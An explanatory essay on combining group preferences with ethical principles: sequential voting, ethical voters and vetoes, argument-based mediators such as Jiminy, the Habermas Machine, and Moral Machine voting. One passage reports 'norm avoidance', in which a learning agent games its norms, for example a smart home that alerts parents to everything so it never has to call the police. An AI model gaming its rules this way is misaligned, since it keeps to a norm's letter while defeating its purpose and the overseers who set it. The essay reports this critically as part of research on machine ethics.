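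In the procedure of Dalla Pozza and colleagues, a program calculates the best overall score each member could still achieve with each value of the next feature. The members vote according to those scores, and the program adds the winning value to everyone's constraints before the next vote. Soft constraints have no parents and children, so members' preferences do not restrict the order of features, but different orders may still give different results. Dalla Pozza and colleagues suggest that a chair could put the most important features first or the members could vote on the order.

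One example shows that losing options can affect the result. Seven members choose values for two features by approval voting, which lets them vote for several values at once. The first election selects *a* for the first feature and *b* for the second. Two members then swap the scores they give to two losing options, *a* for both features and *b* for both. The group now selects *b* for the first feature and *a* for the second, although nobody has changed their mind about how this option compares with the previous winner. The two members give the new winner a score of 0.5, and they gave the previous winner 0.7. Persuading a panel member to think less of one losing plan may therefore change which of the other plans wins.

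*Sequential Voting in Multi-agent Soft Constraint Aggregation* (Cornelio, Pini and colleagues, 2020) compares sequential voting with voting on whole options. The experiment used random preferences for 25 members over five features with five values each, which makes 3,125 options. The table gives the winner's average distance from the best possible outcome, so lower numbers are better.

| Voting rule | Whole options | One feature at a time |
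|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.422 | 0.437 |
| Approval | 0.385 | 0.383 |
| Borda | 0.397 | 0.431 |
| Copeland | 0.409 | 0.462 |

Voting by feature made almost no difference with approval voting but was noticeably worse with the Copeland rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. It also saved by far the most computing time with Copeland, which is unsurprising because 3,125 options form nearly 4.9 million pairs, while five features with five values each form only 50. The researchers report very similar results with data from the travel site TripAdvisor. The experiment measured how well the results suited the members and did not test whether the results obeyed a shared ethical rule.

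### Where ethics can enter the vote

Rossi's slides on moral preferences include alternatives to the extra voter that Greene and colleagues considered. In her diagram of a moral group decision, the voting rule receives each member's preferences and ethical ordering, a social ethical ordering, and a set of shared principles. The diagram does not show how the rule should combine these inputs.

If a group relies only on its members' rankings to make its decisions ethical, each member puts moral considerations before their own preferences and then votes as usual. This works when the group votes on whole plans, everyone ranks the forbidden plan last and the voting rule respects unanimous preferences. It fails when the group votes on each feature separately, because a member who rejects a combination of three feature values cannot express this in three separate votes. It also offers no protection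 if most members have bad principles.

An extra voter can bring in a principle that the members lack, but they can outvote it. Suppose all three panel members are in a hurry and rank surgery at home without monitoring first, surgery at home with monitoring second and surgery on the ward third. An ethical voter puts monitoring at home first, the ward second and the forbidden plan last. Under the Borda rule, the forbidden plan wins:

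| Plan after surgery | Points from members | Points from ethical voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| home, unmonitored | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| home, monitored | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| ward | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Counting the ethical voter twice would reverse this result. But with *N* members who all vote this way, the ethical voter needs a weight of more than *N*/2, so a weight of two would protect patients from a panel of three but not from a panel of nine. A very large weight would let the ethical voter decide everything, even matters on which it has only a slight preference. The panel could give it unlimited weight against forbidden plans and no vote on the others, but this would amount to a hard constraint. An extra voter is better suited to principles that other considerations may outweigh, such as keeping a patient close to family.

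A filter removes forbidden options before the vote. Grandi and colleagues' procedure does this gradually, while a small group can cross out the forbidden plans at the start. Members cannot override a filter by voting, so it is the safest choice for a rule that must never be broken. But it can only permit or forbid each option, and if it removes every option, the group is left without a decision.

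A veto is a check on the result after the vote. It requires someone to judge only one plan, which helps when there are too many to examine in advance. But if the care panel vetoes its result and votes again in the same way, it will get the same result. The panel needs a fallback, and choosing the runner-up is not equivalent to filtering the options first. Suppose five members use the Borda rule to choose among *x*, *y* and *z*:

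- Three members rank *x* first, *z* second and *y* third.
- Two members rank *y* first, *x* second and *z* third.

The totals are 8 for *x*, 4 for *y* and 3 for *z*. If an ethics committee vetoes *x* after the vote and the group takes the runner-up, *y* wins. If the committee removes *x* before the vote, *z* beats *y* by three votes to two. Vetoing after the vote lets a forbidden option influence the choice between two permitted ones, which is a good reason to remove forbidden options first whenever the group can.

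Ethics can also determine the rule for aggregating preferences. In *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, Woodgate (2023) simulates a shared smart-heating system that applies different ethical principles to its users' preferences. In preliminary results, maximin, which puts the worst-off user first, led to the highest payoffs, while egalitarianism was more suitable for distributing resources fairly. A group may thus make a moral choice when it picks a voting rule, even if it never writes down a principle.

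### What fusion would have to do

Greene and colleagues propose replacing preference aggregation with fusion. They state the aims of fusion but do not define a function that turns the members' preferences, values and principles into a decision. They also expect ethical principles to be much more complex than the constraints in the work of Grandi and colleagues, so they do not consider the procedure in that work a complete solution.

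Rossi suggests combining a single member's preferences and ethics by writing each as a CP-net and merging the two, with priority given to the moral one, so that preferences decide only where they are consistent with the ethical theory. A simple version of fusion could then remove forbidden plans, merge each member's preferences with a shared moral order, and hold a vote.

The outcome of this version would depend heavily on how much choice the moral order leaves the members. If the panel used its earlier CP-net as the moral order, the single best plan would be surgery on the ward without monitoring, and all three members would have to vote for it, whatever the patient wanted. If the moral order contained only the safety rule, the merged ballots would be the same as the original ones, and the panel would tie three ways again. A useful fusion needs principles between these extremes, or thresholds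 that let members depart from the best ethical option.

Rossi also proposes a condition for testing such procedures, which she calls the monotonicity of moral preference aggregation. If a member adopts a more moral preference order, the group's choice should become more moral too. Taken literally, this is impossible when the group has already made the best choice, so a more workable version requires only that the choice does not become less moral. Let *E* be the moral order and let *R*ᵢ′ be closer to *E* than *R*ᵢ. If member *i* changes from *R*ᵢ to *R*ᵢ′ and nobody else changes, then

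*F*(*R*₁, …, *R*ᵢ′, …, *R*ₙ) should rank at least as high in *E* as *F*(*R*₁, …, *R*ᵢ, …, *R*ₙ).

Majority voting by feature can fail even this weaker test if "more moral" refers to the plan a member asks for. In the following example the clinician has changed their ballot, and the panel's CP-net again serves as the moral order:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | surgery, ward, monitored | surgery, ward, monitored |
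| Patient's representative | drug, home, unmonitored | drug, home, monitored |
| Machine | surgery, ward, unmonitored | surgery, ward, unmonitored |
| Group's choice | surgery, ward, unmonitored | surgery, ward, monitored |

The representative's plan rises from fifth to fourth in the moral order, because monitoring is better for a patient at home. But the group's choice falls from first to second, because monitoring is worse on the ward. All of these plans obey the safety rule, so deleting forbidden values would not help.

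The representative wanted a monitor for a patient at home, but the vote applied this preference to a patient on the ward. If the panel chose the place first, and the representative's CP-net expressed a preference for monitoring only at home, the representative would then vote against monitoring and the group would keep its original choice. Sequential voting with CP-nets therefore avoids this failure, but Grandi and colleagues do not prove that it always satisfies Rossi's condition. They discuss monotonicity in the usual sense for voting rules, which is that extra support for a winning option should not make it lose.

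Proving such a result requires a definition of what makes one preference order more moral than another. Rossi suggests measuring distance from a moral code. She and her colleagues later developed distances between CP-nets that could serve this purpose, but these do not reflect the ethical importance of each disagreement. A member could correct several trivial preferences, adopt one dangerous one, and still move closer to the code. The group's choice might then become less moral, and the voting procedure would not be to blame.

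The members may also have different moral orders. Greene and colleagues ask whether individual and collective principles need different models, and Rossi's diagram contains both, but neither explains how to get from one to the other. Voting on the moral orders can recreate the original problem. Suppose the clinician ranks health above privacy and privacy above closeness to family, the representative ranks privacy above family and family above health, and the machine ranks family above health and health above privacy. By two votes to one, the panel puts health above privacy, privacy above family and family above health, so it has no consistent moral order for fusion to prioritize. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Grandi shows that it has the same cause as the forbidden care plan, because transitivity is itself a rule about three judgments at once.

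## Reaching consensus or compromise through argument and mediation

A vote records what members want but not why, so it can't correct a preference based on a misunderstanding. Suppose the patient's representative on the care panel asked for the drug only because surgery at home requires a monitor, which they think is a camera in the bedroom. The clinician explains that the monitor is a wristband that measures pulse and oxygen. The representative then switches to the clinician's plan, surgery at home with monitoring, which wins by two votes to one. This breaks the panel's three-way tie without weights, quotas or a new order of voting.

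Exchanging reasons can also lead a group to an answer that averaging its members' opinions would miss. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave groups of four language-model agents a staffing problem. Every agent knew the normal workload and one private fact about the coming week. For example, if the normal number of workers is 10 and the four facts call for 2, 2, 3 and 4 more, the agents begin with estimates of 12, 12, 13 and 14. The correct answer is 21, the normal number plus all four increases. No average or median of the estimates can reach it, because it is higher than all of them.

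Gao ran 240 ten-round discussions in which agents explained their estimates and 240 in which they sent only numbers. With explanations, 220 groups ended with an accurate median and close agreement, compared with 8 groups with only numbers. In a harder task for six agents, two facts described the same contract in different units, and another contract had fallen through. In this task, 92 groups with explanations were both accurate and in close agreement, compared with one group with only numbers. Another 72 groups with explanations had an accurate median, but their members still disagreed, and 37 groups with only numbers agreed on a wrong answer.

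These groups contained no people, and Gao used only eight versions of each task. Moral disputes also rarely have a known correct answer. The explanations helped because they contained facts that other members lacked, so the result is most relevant to disputes that are partly about facts, as many care panel disputes are.

### From norms to arguments

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a way for a machine to settle moral disagreements between stakeholders, such as a user, a manufacturer or a legal system, by comparing their reasons. A program inside the machine represents each stakeholder. The machine does not count how many stakeholders favour an action, and no stakeholder automatically overrules the others.

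One example is a smart home whose sensors detect that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. Each stakeholder supplies norms, which are rules about how to classify a situation or what to do in it, along with the values behind them. The parents' norms classify the smoking as bad behaviour, require the home to tell them about bad behaviour, and rule out calling the police once the parents know. The legal norms classify the smoking as illegal and require a call to the police. The manufacturer wants to treat its customers well, so it doesn't want the home to report them unless the law requires it.

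A program builds arguments from these norms and the facts. The teenager adds a claim about medical use, and the sensors supply evidence against it.

| Argument | Source | Content | Values | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | parents | Don't alert the police, because the parents will deal with it | health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
| B | law | Alert the police, because the behaviour is illegal | health, legality | A, C |
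| C | manufacturer | Don't alert the police, because customers deserve privacy | good to consumers, privacy | B |
| D | teenager | Medical use does not count as illegal | none | B |
| E | sensors | The use is recreational | none | D |

An argument can attack another by contradicting its conclusion, contradicting one of its assumptions, or breaking the link between its premises and its conclusion. A and B have contradictory conclusions. E contradicts D's assumption that the use is medical. D leaves intact the premise that the teenager is smoking but breaks the link between that premise and the conclusion that the behaviour is illegal.

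The program then looks for acceptable sets of arguments. No argument in such a set may attack another, and the set must answer every attack from outside by attacking the attacker. The program keeps only sets that it cannot enlarge without breaking these conditions. Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every such set and D to none. A and C are compatible with each other but not with B. This leaves two sets:

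- {B, E}: alert the police.
- {A, C, E}: do not alert the police.

If the sensors had no evidence about the purpose of the smoking, D would defeat B, and the only acceptable set would be {A, C, D}. One unanswered argument from the teenager would then overrule the legal argument, however many stakeholders supported calling the police.

### How the ranking of values decides

To choose between the two sets, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of the values from most to least important: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. The set {B, E} promotes legality and health, while {A, C, E} promotes every value except legality. Because the ranking compares only single values, the program needs a further principle to compare sets of values.

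Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be two sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, *V*₁ is at least as good as *V*₂ if, for every value in *V*₂, *V*₁ contains one that ranks at least as high. Under the "elitist" principle, *V*₁ is at least as good if *V*₂ contains some value that ranks no higher than any value in *V*₁. When a single ranking covers all the values, the democratic principle compares the best value in each set, and the elitist principle compares the worst.

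The democratic principle therefore selects {B, E}, because legality ranks first. The home calls the police, although {A, C, E} promotes more values and has the support of two stakeholders out of three. The elitist principle produces a tie, because the lowest value in both sets is health. Small changes to the inputs can reverse these results:

| Inputs | Democratic principle | Elitist principle |
|---|---|---|
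| Original ranking and values | alert the police | tie |
| Responsibility ranks above legality | do not alert | tie |
| Original ranking, but the parents' argument no longer cites health | alert the police | do not alert |

The last row is troubling because the parents' case becomes stronger under the elitist principle if they stop mentioning their child's health, which has the lowest rank and lowers the ranking of their set. A stakeholder who understood the method could leave out a sincerely held value to strengthen their case.

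Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the values and rank them, although users might set the ranking for machines that can do little damage. They regard the choice of ranking as an unsolved problem and suggest that it may need a further round of argument. They also note that a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

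The result is an agreement only in a limited sense. The program finds a position that is defensible under its norms, but the parents may be furious when the police arrive. Consensus requires the members themselves to accept the outcome, and nobody in this example has asked whether they do.

### Precedence as a last resort

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer assume a general ranking of values or stakeholders, since people may not agree on one. Their version has four steps, and the program can stop as soon as the recommended obligations no longer conflict:

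1. Apply each stakeholder's norms separately.
2. Put all the arguments together, so that one stakeholder's arguments can attack another's.
3. Pool the norms, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. Apply rules that give one stakeholder precedence over another in the present circumstances.

One example is a smart speaker that records a conversation about a serious danger to society. The stakeholders are the user, the manufacturer and the law. After the second step, the speaker can either protect its users' privacy, or report the danger and collect data without permission. Pooling the stakeholders' norms makes the conflict harder to resolve. One of the manufacturer's norms classifies a company registered in Norway as doing business there legally, and a legal norm requires such businesses to follow the European Union's data protection regulation. Together, these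 norms produce a new argument against collecting data without permission, which leaves the program with three acceptable sets instead of two.

The fourth step gives the law precedence over the manufacturer because the speaker collects personal data, and over the user because of the danger. The speaker reports the danger, complies with the law and the data protection regulation, and does not protect the user's privacy. If there were no danger, the user would take precedence over the law.

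Stopping early avoids favouring a stakeholder when the arguments already settle the matter. Liao and colleagues also prevent stakeholders from using their own opinions to give themselves precedence. But somebody has to write the precedence rules, and even with those rules, more than one acceptable set of arguments may remain. The machine could then choose as if it had no adviser.

In the extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues defend settling conflicts between stakeholders while the machine is in use, even if people must foresee the sensitive situations anyway and could settle the conflicts before selling it. Their reason is that the stakeholders may change during the machine's life. Running the arguments each time also records who supported which decision, and this record can later help explain the decision.

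Neither version comes with an experiment on people. Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that methods of this kind often struggle in large environments where the consequences of an action are uncertain. His system therefore combines advisers that argue about norms with an agent that learns by trial and error. It also includes an algorithm that extracts arguments from data, because writing them all by hand is slow.

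Alcaraz warns of "norm avoidance", in which the agent learns to get around its norms. For instance, a smart home rewarded for never calling the police might alert the parents to everything, because their norm forbids the call once they know. The home would obey the norm but make it useless.

### Mediation by the Habermas Machine

Jiminy can only choose among arguments that stakeholders have supplied, so it could not suggest giving the parents a day to respond before the home calls the police. A mediator can write such a proposal and ask the members whether they would accept it.

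Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine at this task. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The machine communicates privately with each member, as some human mediators do. The procedure for each question takes about 15 minutes:

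1. Each member writes a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The members rank these candidates themselves, and the same voting rule determines the winner.
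6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, and the members vote again.

The voting rule keeps nearly identical drafts from splitting the support for their shared position. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* mentions 32 as a possible number of candidates and the Schulze method as a suitable rule. It also reports that the simulated election contributed most to the members' approval of the statements. This kind of mediation still relies on counting votes, but the machine counts predicted votes on many possible wordings, which a human mediator could hardly do.

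### What the 2024 experiments found

Altogether, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part. They usually worked in groups of five, discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups and making one person in each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that their group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, and their groups had no round of critiques, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms an experienced mediator who can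 revise a draft.

The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether members preferred the revised version simply because they had worked on it longer, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people, in which the machine received the critiques for some revised statements but not for others. Members ranked the statements revised with their critiques above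 those revised without them.

Members' own positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller share of a group from the larger, so a group split 80 to 20 per cent scored 60 points. This score rose after machine mediation but not after members read each other's opinions without a mediator. Support for the majority position grew, although the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight after the critiques. The team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of a representative sample of the British population.

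### Criticisms and later proposals

The machine used Chinchilla, a language model that was already old in 2024, so its writing is a poor guide to what mediators built on current models could do. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* considers building a mediator from ordinary chatbots with suitable instructions. Even with better writing, the outcome would also depend on how well the machine predicts each member's ranking.

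These predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They would each have one vote in the simulated election, but the machine might fill in their ballots wrongly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests accounting for each prediction's uncertainty and using voting rules whose results a few errors cannot easily change. These remedies help less if the errors always affect the same people. The real votes offer some protection, but members can vote only for candidates that survived the simulated election.

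Designers can also change how the machine treats minorities. An earlier system in the same line of research was tested with several rules, from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that methods that add up how strongly people feel about each option let them gain influence by exaggerating. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by using rankings, but rankings don't show how much a member would lose.

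*Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Members who write privately to a machine may approve a good statement without having to answer one another. On a care panel, this could matter after the decision, because the clinician and the representative will have to work together if the patient's condition changes.

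### Do shared principles make agreement easier?

Greene and colleagues claimed that shared values and principles would make consensus or compromise easier to reach. One argument is that principles reduce the number of options in dispute. Suppose three members each pick one of *k* permissible plans at random. They all pick the same plan with probability 1/*k*². This is 1 in 64 with all eight of the care panel's plans, and 1 in 49 with the seven that obey the safety rule. If the panel's principles left only two plans, it would be 1 in 4. Real members don't choose at random, but the example shows why a rule that excludes only one plan does little to help them agree.

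Principles can also give members common premises. In a variation of the smart-speaker example, Liao and colleagues replace the legal norm on data protection with a permission not to protect users' privacy. Pooling the norms then removes every conflict, whereas in the original example it created new ones. Accepting each other's norms can therefore help or hinder agreement, depending on the norms.

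A group can also agree without shared principles. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people can accept the same result for different reasons. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species because they value nature in itself, because they want a stable ecosystem, or because the species might yield a medicine. On the care panel, the clinician might choose the ward to reduce the risk of infection, the representative because the patient's daughter works nearby, and the machine because its model predicts fewer complications. Requiring them to agree on a principle first would start an argument they don't need to settle.

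Such an agreement may not last. If the daughter changes jobs, the representative no longer has a reason to prefer the ward, and the panel has no common principle to apply to the new situation. Shared principles may therefore be more useful for a series of related decisions than for a single one.

Sunstein also describes people who accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. The same can happen with values. In the smart home example, the parents and the law both cite the teenager's health, but the parents' argument leads to a family conversation and the law's to a call to the police. Members can even hold the same values but rank them so differently that majority voting produces a cycle.

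Calling something a principle may also make compromise harder. A patient who finds a monitor annoying might accept it in return for going home a day earlier. If the patient instead considers it a violation of their dignity, they may refuse any trade, and other members may feel they should not even offer one.

The experiments on machine mediation don't show whether shared principles affect agreement. Tessler and colleagues varied who wrote the statements and whether the machine saw the critiques, but they did not compare groups that shared principles with groups that did not. A direct test would have some groups adopt a list of principles before deliberating, then measure how often each kind of group agreed and whether its members applied the agreement in the same way to a new case.

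For now, the claim is plausible for principles that rule out many options or set which value has priority, but much weaker for a list of values such as safety, dignity and privacy, which nearly everyone can accept before the disagreement begins.

### Compromise and vague wording

A mediator can get everyone's approval by avoiding the disputed question. All three members of the care panel could sign this statement: "The patient should recover wherever their safety and dignity are best protected." The clinician would take it to mean at home with a monitor, the representative would take it to mean at home without one, and the machine would take it to mean on the ward. The panel would still not have agreed on where the patient should recover or whether to use a monitor at home.

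By contrast, another proposal might combine surgery with recovery at home, using a wristband monitor for the first three nights and no camera. The representative accepts a monitor, the machine drops its recommendation of recovery on the ward, and the clinician accepts a shorter period of monitoring than they wanted. Each member's concession is clear, and a nurse would know what to do.

The panel can test a statement by asking each member separately to list the plans it permits. The statement settles the decision only if every member lists the same single plan. If the lists differ, the members have approved different things. If every member lists the same five plans, they understand the statement in the same way but still have to choose one.

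The Habermas Machine does not apply this test. It selects statements for predicted approval, and a vague statement gives members little to object to. The outside judges found its statements clear and informative, which is some evidence that it did not simply write platitudes. But a statement can clearly describe a disagreement without resolving it, and the participants did not have to carry out a decision together. A mediator for a care panel should draft plans, or at least reject drafts that members interpret differently.

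Vague wording can be useful when a question can wait. A hospital committee might agree that patients' families "should be involved" and leave the details to each department. A panel with a patient to discharge tonight can't leave the details for later. If the panel doesn't specify whether to use a monitor, the nurse on duty will have to decide, despite having had no part in the agreement.

### Agreements that break a safety constraint

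A mediator that looks only for proposals the group will approve may also find one that the group should not accept. The hurried care panel that outvoted the ethical voter, for instance, would unanimously accept surgery followed by unmonitored recovery at home.

One argument against letting the mediator block agreements it considers unsafe is that it would then have more power than the members, who can be outvoted, even though it has no vote itself. It may also misjudge safety, for example by treating a patient as unmonitored when an intensive-care nurse is at the bedside. Members who expect a refusal might also leave out facts or describe the plan misleadingly.

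These objections are strong if the mediator invents its own limits, but much weaker if the panel adopted the safety rule beforehand and told the mediator to apply it. The mediator should then refuse to draft or record the forbidden plan, name the rule it breaks, and offer permissible alternatives. Members who think the rule is wrong can ask whoever has authority over it for an exception, which requires them to make the request openly. For a soft constraint, the mediator should explain the downside of violating it and let the members decide.

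In a system like the Habermas Machine, the check should come before the simulated election. Otherwise a forbidden draft could affect which permissible draft wins, as it can in an ordinary vote. The machine must also check every revision, because a critique such as "the patient hates equipment" could lead it to restore the forbidden plan in gentler words. A vague statement may also permit the forbidden plan without mentioning it. Asking members which plans they think the statement permits would expose this.

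Liao and colleagues describe a version of Jiminy that blocks any action it does not recommend, and they consider giving users a switch to turn it off. The switch would protect users from bad rules, but if they could use it at will, they could escape good rules too. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who bears the risk. A competent patient who understands the danger and refuses a monitor has a much stronger claim to override the rule than three panel members in a hurry.

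## Choosing the principles and deciding who may choose them

The care panel's safety rule could have come from several sources. A law might forbid hospitals to leave patients unmonitored after surgery, a medical association might put the ban in its professional code, or an ethics committee might write the rule after studying past accidents. The hospital could also ask patients and staff what they find acceptable.

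People can read laws and professional codes, challenge them and hold someone responsible for them. But they are usually too general to settle a particular plan. The panel can't tell from a duty to provide "appropriate aftercare" whether a wristband monitor is enough. Experts can supply the missing detail because they know how often such monitors fail, but their expertise doesn't determine how much risk a patient should accept to sleep at home.

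Rossi and Mattei point out that ethical principles vary between cultures and change over time, so a machine sold worldwide can't rely on one permanent list. They also ask whether human values suit machines, which can do things that people can't but lack feelings such as guilt and empathy. A code that tells clinicians to use their judgement partly relies on those feelings, so a machine would probably need more explicit instructions.

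### Learning from the Moral Machine

Where ethicists disagree, designers can ask the public. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) took this approach for self-driving cars, using data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a car with failed brakes should sacrifice. Each session has 13 dilemmas. Altogether, 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 choices.

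The system works in four steps:

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate from each person's choices how much weight they give to each feature of an outcome.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single summary model.
4. In a new dilemma, use the summary model to predict people's preferences among the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

An outcome has 23 features. They cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs, and how many there are in total. Let *x* be an outcome's list of features and *β* a voter's list of weights. The voter's typical score for the outcome is *β*·*x*, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the model adds random, normally distributed noise to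 each score. The probability that the voter prefers *x* to *z* is then

P(*x* ≻ *z*) = Φ(*β*·(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 84 per cent. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

Averaging lets a car decide in a split second, because the car needs one list of weights instead of 1.3 million. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other voting rules, when applied to the summary model, all accept the outcome with the highest typical score as a winner. The choice of voting rule therefore seems to matter little, but the designers had already chosen how to combine the voters' views when they used averaging in the third step.

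In 3,000 test dilemmas, the researchers compared the summary model's choices with a Borda vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. Averaging therefore lost little of what the individual models contained, but the test doesn't show that those models were accurate. The program had to estimate 23 weights for each voter from only about 14 answers. In a simulation with ten features, models based on 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for models based on 100 choices.

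A car would use this system only if it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

### Virtual democracy and a food charity

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies this general approach, in which software learns models of individual people and combines their predicted preferences on each new dilemma. Because predictions contain errors, the paper looks for voting rules that are likely to give the same result on predicted preferences as on true ones. It proves that the Borda rule has this property and that rules which follow consistent head-to-head majorities do not. Intuitively, a few wrong predictions can reverse a close head-to-head contest, while a Borda score also depends on how voters rank every other option.

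Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried virtual democracy with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The charity has to choose a recipient for each donation, which *WeBuildAI* presents as a trade-off between equity and efficiency. For instance, the closest pantry may not be the one that needs the food most.

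The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work. They compared pairs of possible recipients, and many answered up to 100 questions. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, the resulting models predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* reports that taking part improved procedural fairness. This is good evidence that a small, informed group can express its views in this way, but weaker evidence that the resulting policy was right, because the beliefs themselves may be mistaken.

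Such projects can also give participants less power than they seem to. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) analysed 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. A hospital would do the same if it asked patients to compare 100 pairs of care plans but gave them no say in which features the plans included.

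Developers of language models rely on similar comparisons. Annotators choose between two responses, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the usual method ranks responses as the Borda rule would, by how likely each is to be preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. The paper concludes that this favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses with deep support. A care panel that uses a language model may therefore be relying on a voting rule that none of its members chose.

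### Hasty answers and popular mistakes

Visitors to a website may answer a dilemma within seconds and without discussing it with anyone. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some voters are poorly informed or don't think for long enough, but they believe that much of this noise cancels out when the system combines many votes, and they cite the hope that individual moral mistakes do too.

Averaging works for mistakes that point in different directions, but it can't correct for something that a million people in a hurry all overlook. For example, people comparing recovery at home with recovery on a ward may all imagine a patient with a family and forget about patients who live alone. Better statistics can help with the small number of answers per voter, and Noothigattu and colleagues mention later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution.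 But these methods predict hasty answers more accurately without making the answers more considered. A better solution, used by the food charity, is to ask people who know the problem and give them time.

People may answer a survey of moral preferences carefully and still be wrong. Like the queue-jumping study, such a survey describes what people accept. If most people in a town would put smokers last for every treatment, the survey would reflect that view whether or not it was right. Defenders of the voting approach reply that nobody has a formal specification of the true ethical principles, so society's view is the best available approximation. This is a good reason to consult people, but it is less persuasive when there are strong arguments that the majority is mistaken.

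Designers have to make some of these judgments before anyone votes. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that letting gender or profession affect who lives and dies is contentious. If designers remove these features, the system can't give them any weight, whatever the voters think. Leaving out features can also distort the answers. The Moral Machine data contain no information about probabilities or degrees of harm, so a voter can't distinguish a broken leg from a death.

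As a next step, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding ethical and legal principles over time and using the vote only where the principles don't lead to a decision. This would protect smokers if one of the principles forbade discriminating against them, but somebody would have to choose that principle over the majority's objection.

### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the averaging step in a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights. They treat each group's list of weights as an arrow and measure disagreement by the angle between the arrows. If differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on half of all pairs of outcomes when their arrows are at a right angle, and on all pairs when they point in opposite directions.

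The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. For a minority of 30 per cent, their model gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 90° | 50 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 150° | 83 per cent | 13 per cent |

The minority gets almost its proportional share when the groups nearly agree, and much less when they disagree about most things.

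These figures assume honest answers. If the groups can choose what to report, the majority can exaggerate its position. When the groups' arrows are at a right angle, the majority can cancel the minority's influence exactly by reporting an arrow tilted about 25 degrees away from the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither group can do better by changing only its own. No such pair exists if the groups have nearly opposite views and are similar in size.

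Few visitors to Moral Machine would have tried to manipulate an average over more than a million people, and visitors could not enter their weights directly. Manipulation is a more serious risk in a hospital, where staff and patients' groups know what the others want. The minority gets a smaller share even when everyone is honest.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first takes the median of each weight. This gives no individual a reason to lie, but in their two-group model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second picks one person at random and uses that person's weights. This also rewards honesty, and a 30 per cent minority wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. Because it uses one person's complete preferences, it can't combine several permissible ballots into a forbidden plan either. But it ignores everyone else, and economists have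 objected that it leaves too much to chance. A patient could reasonably complain if a lottery let the one employee who considers monitors a waste of money set the hospital's monitoring policy.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that people with conflicting values need ways to debate those values as well as better voting rules. A minority may care more about avoiding the few outcomes that would harm it most than about winning its share of disputes.

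### Collective consent

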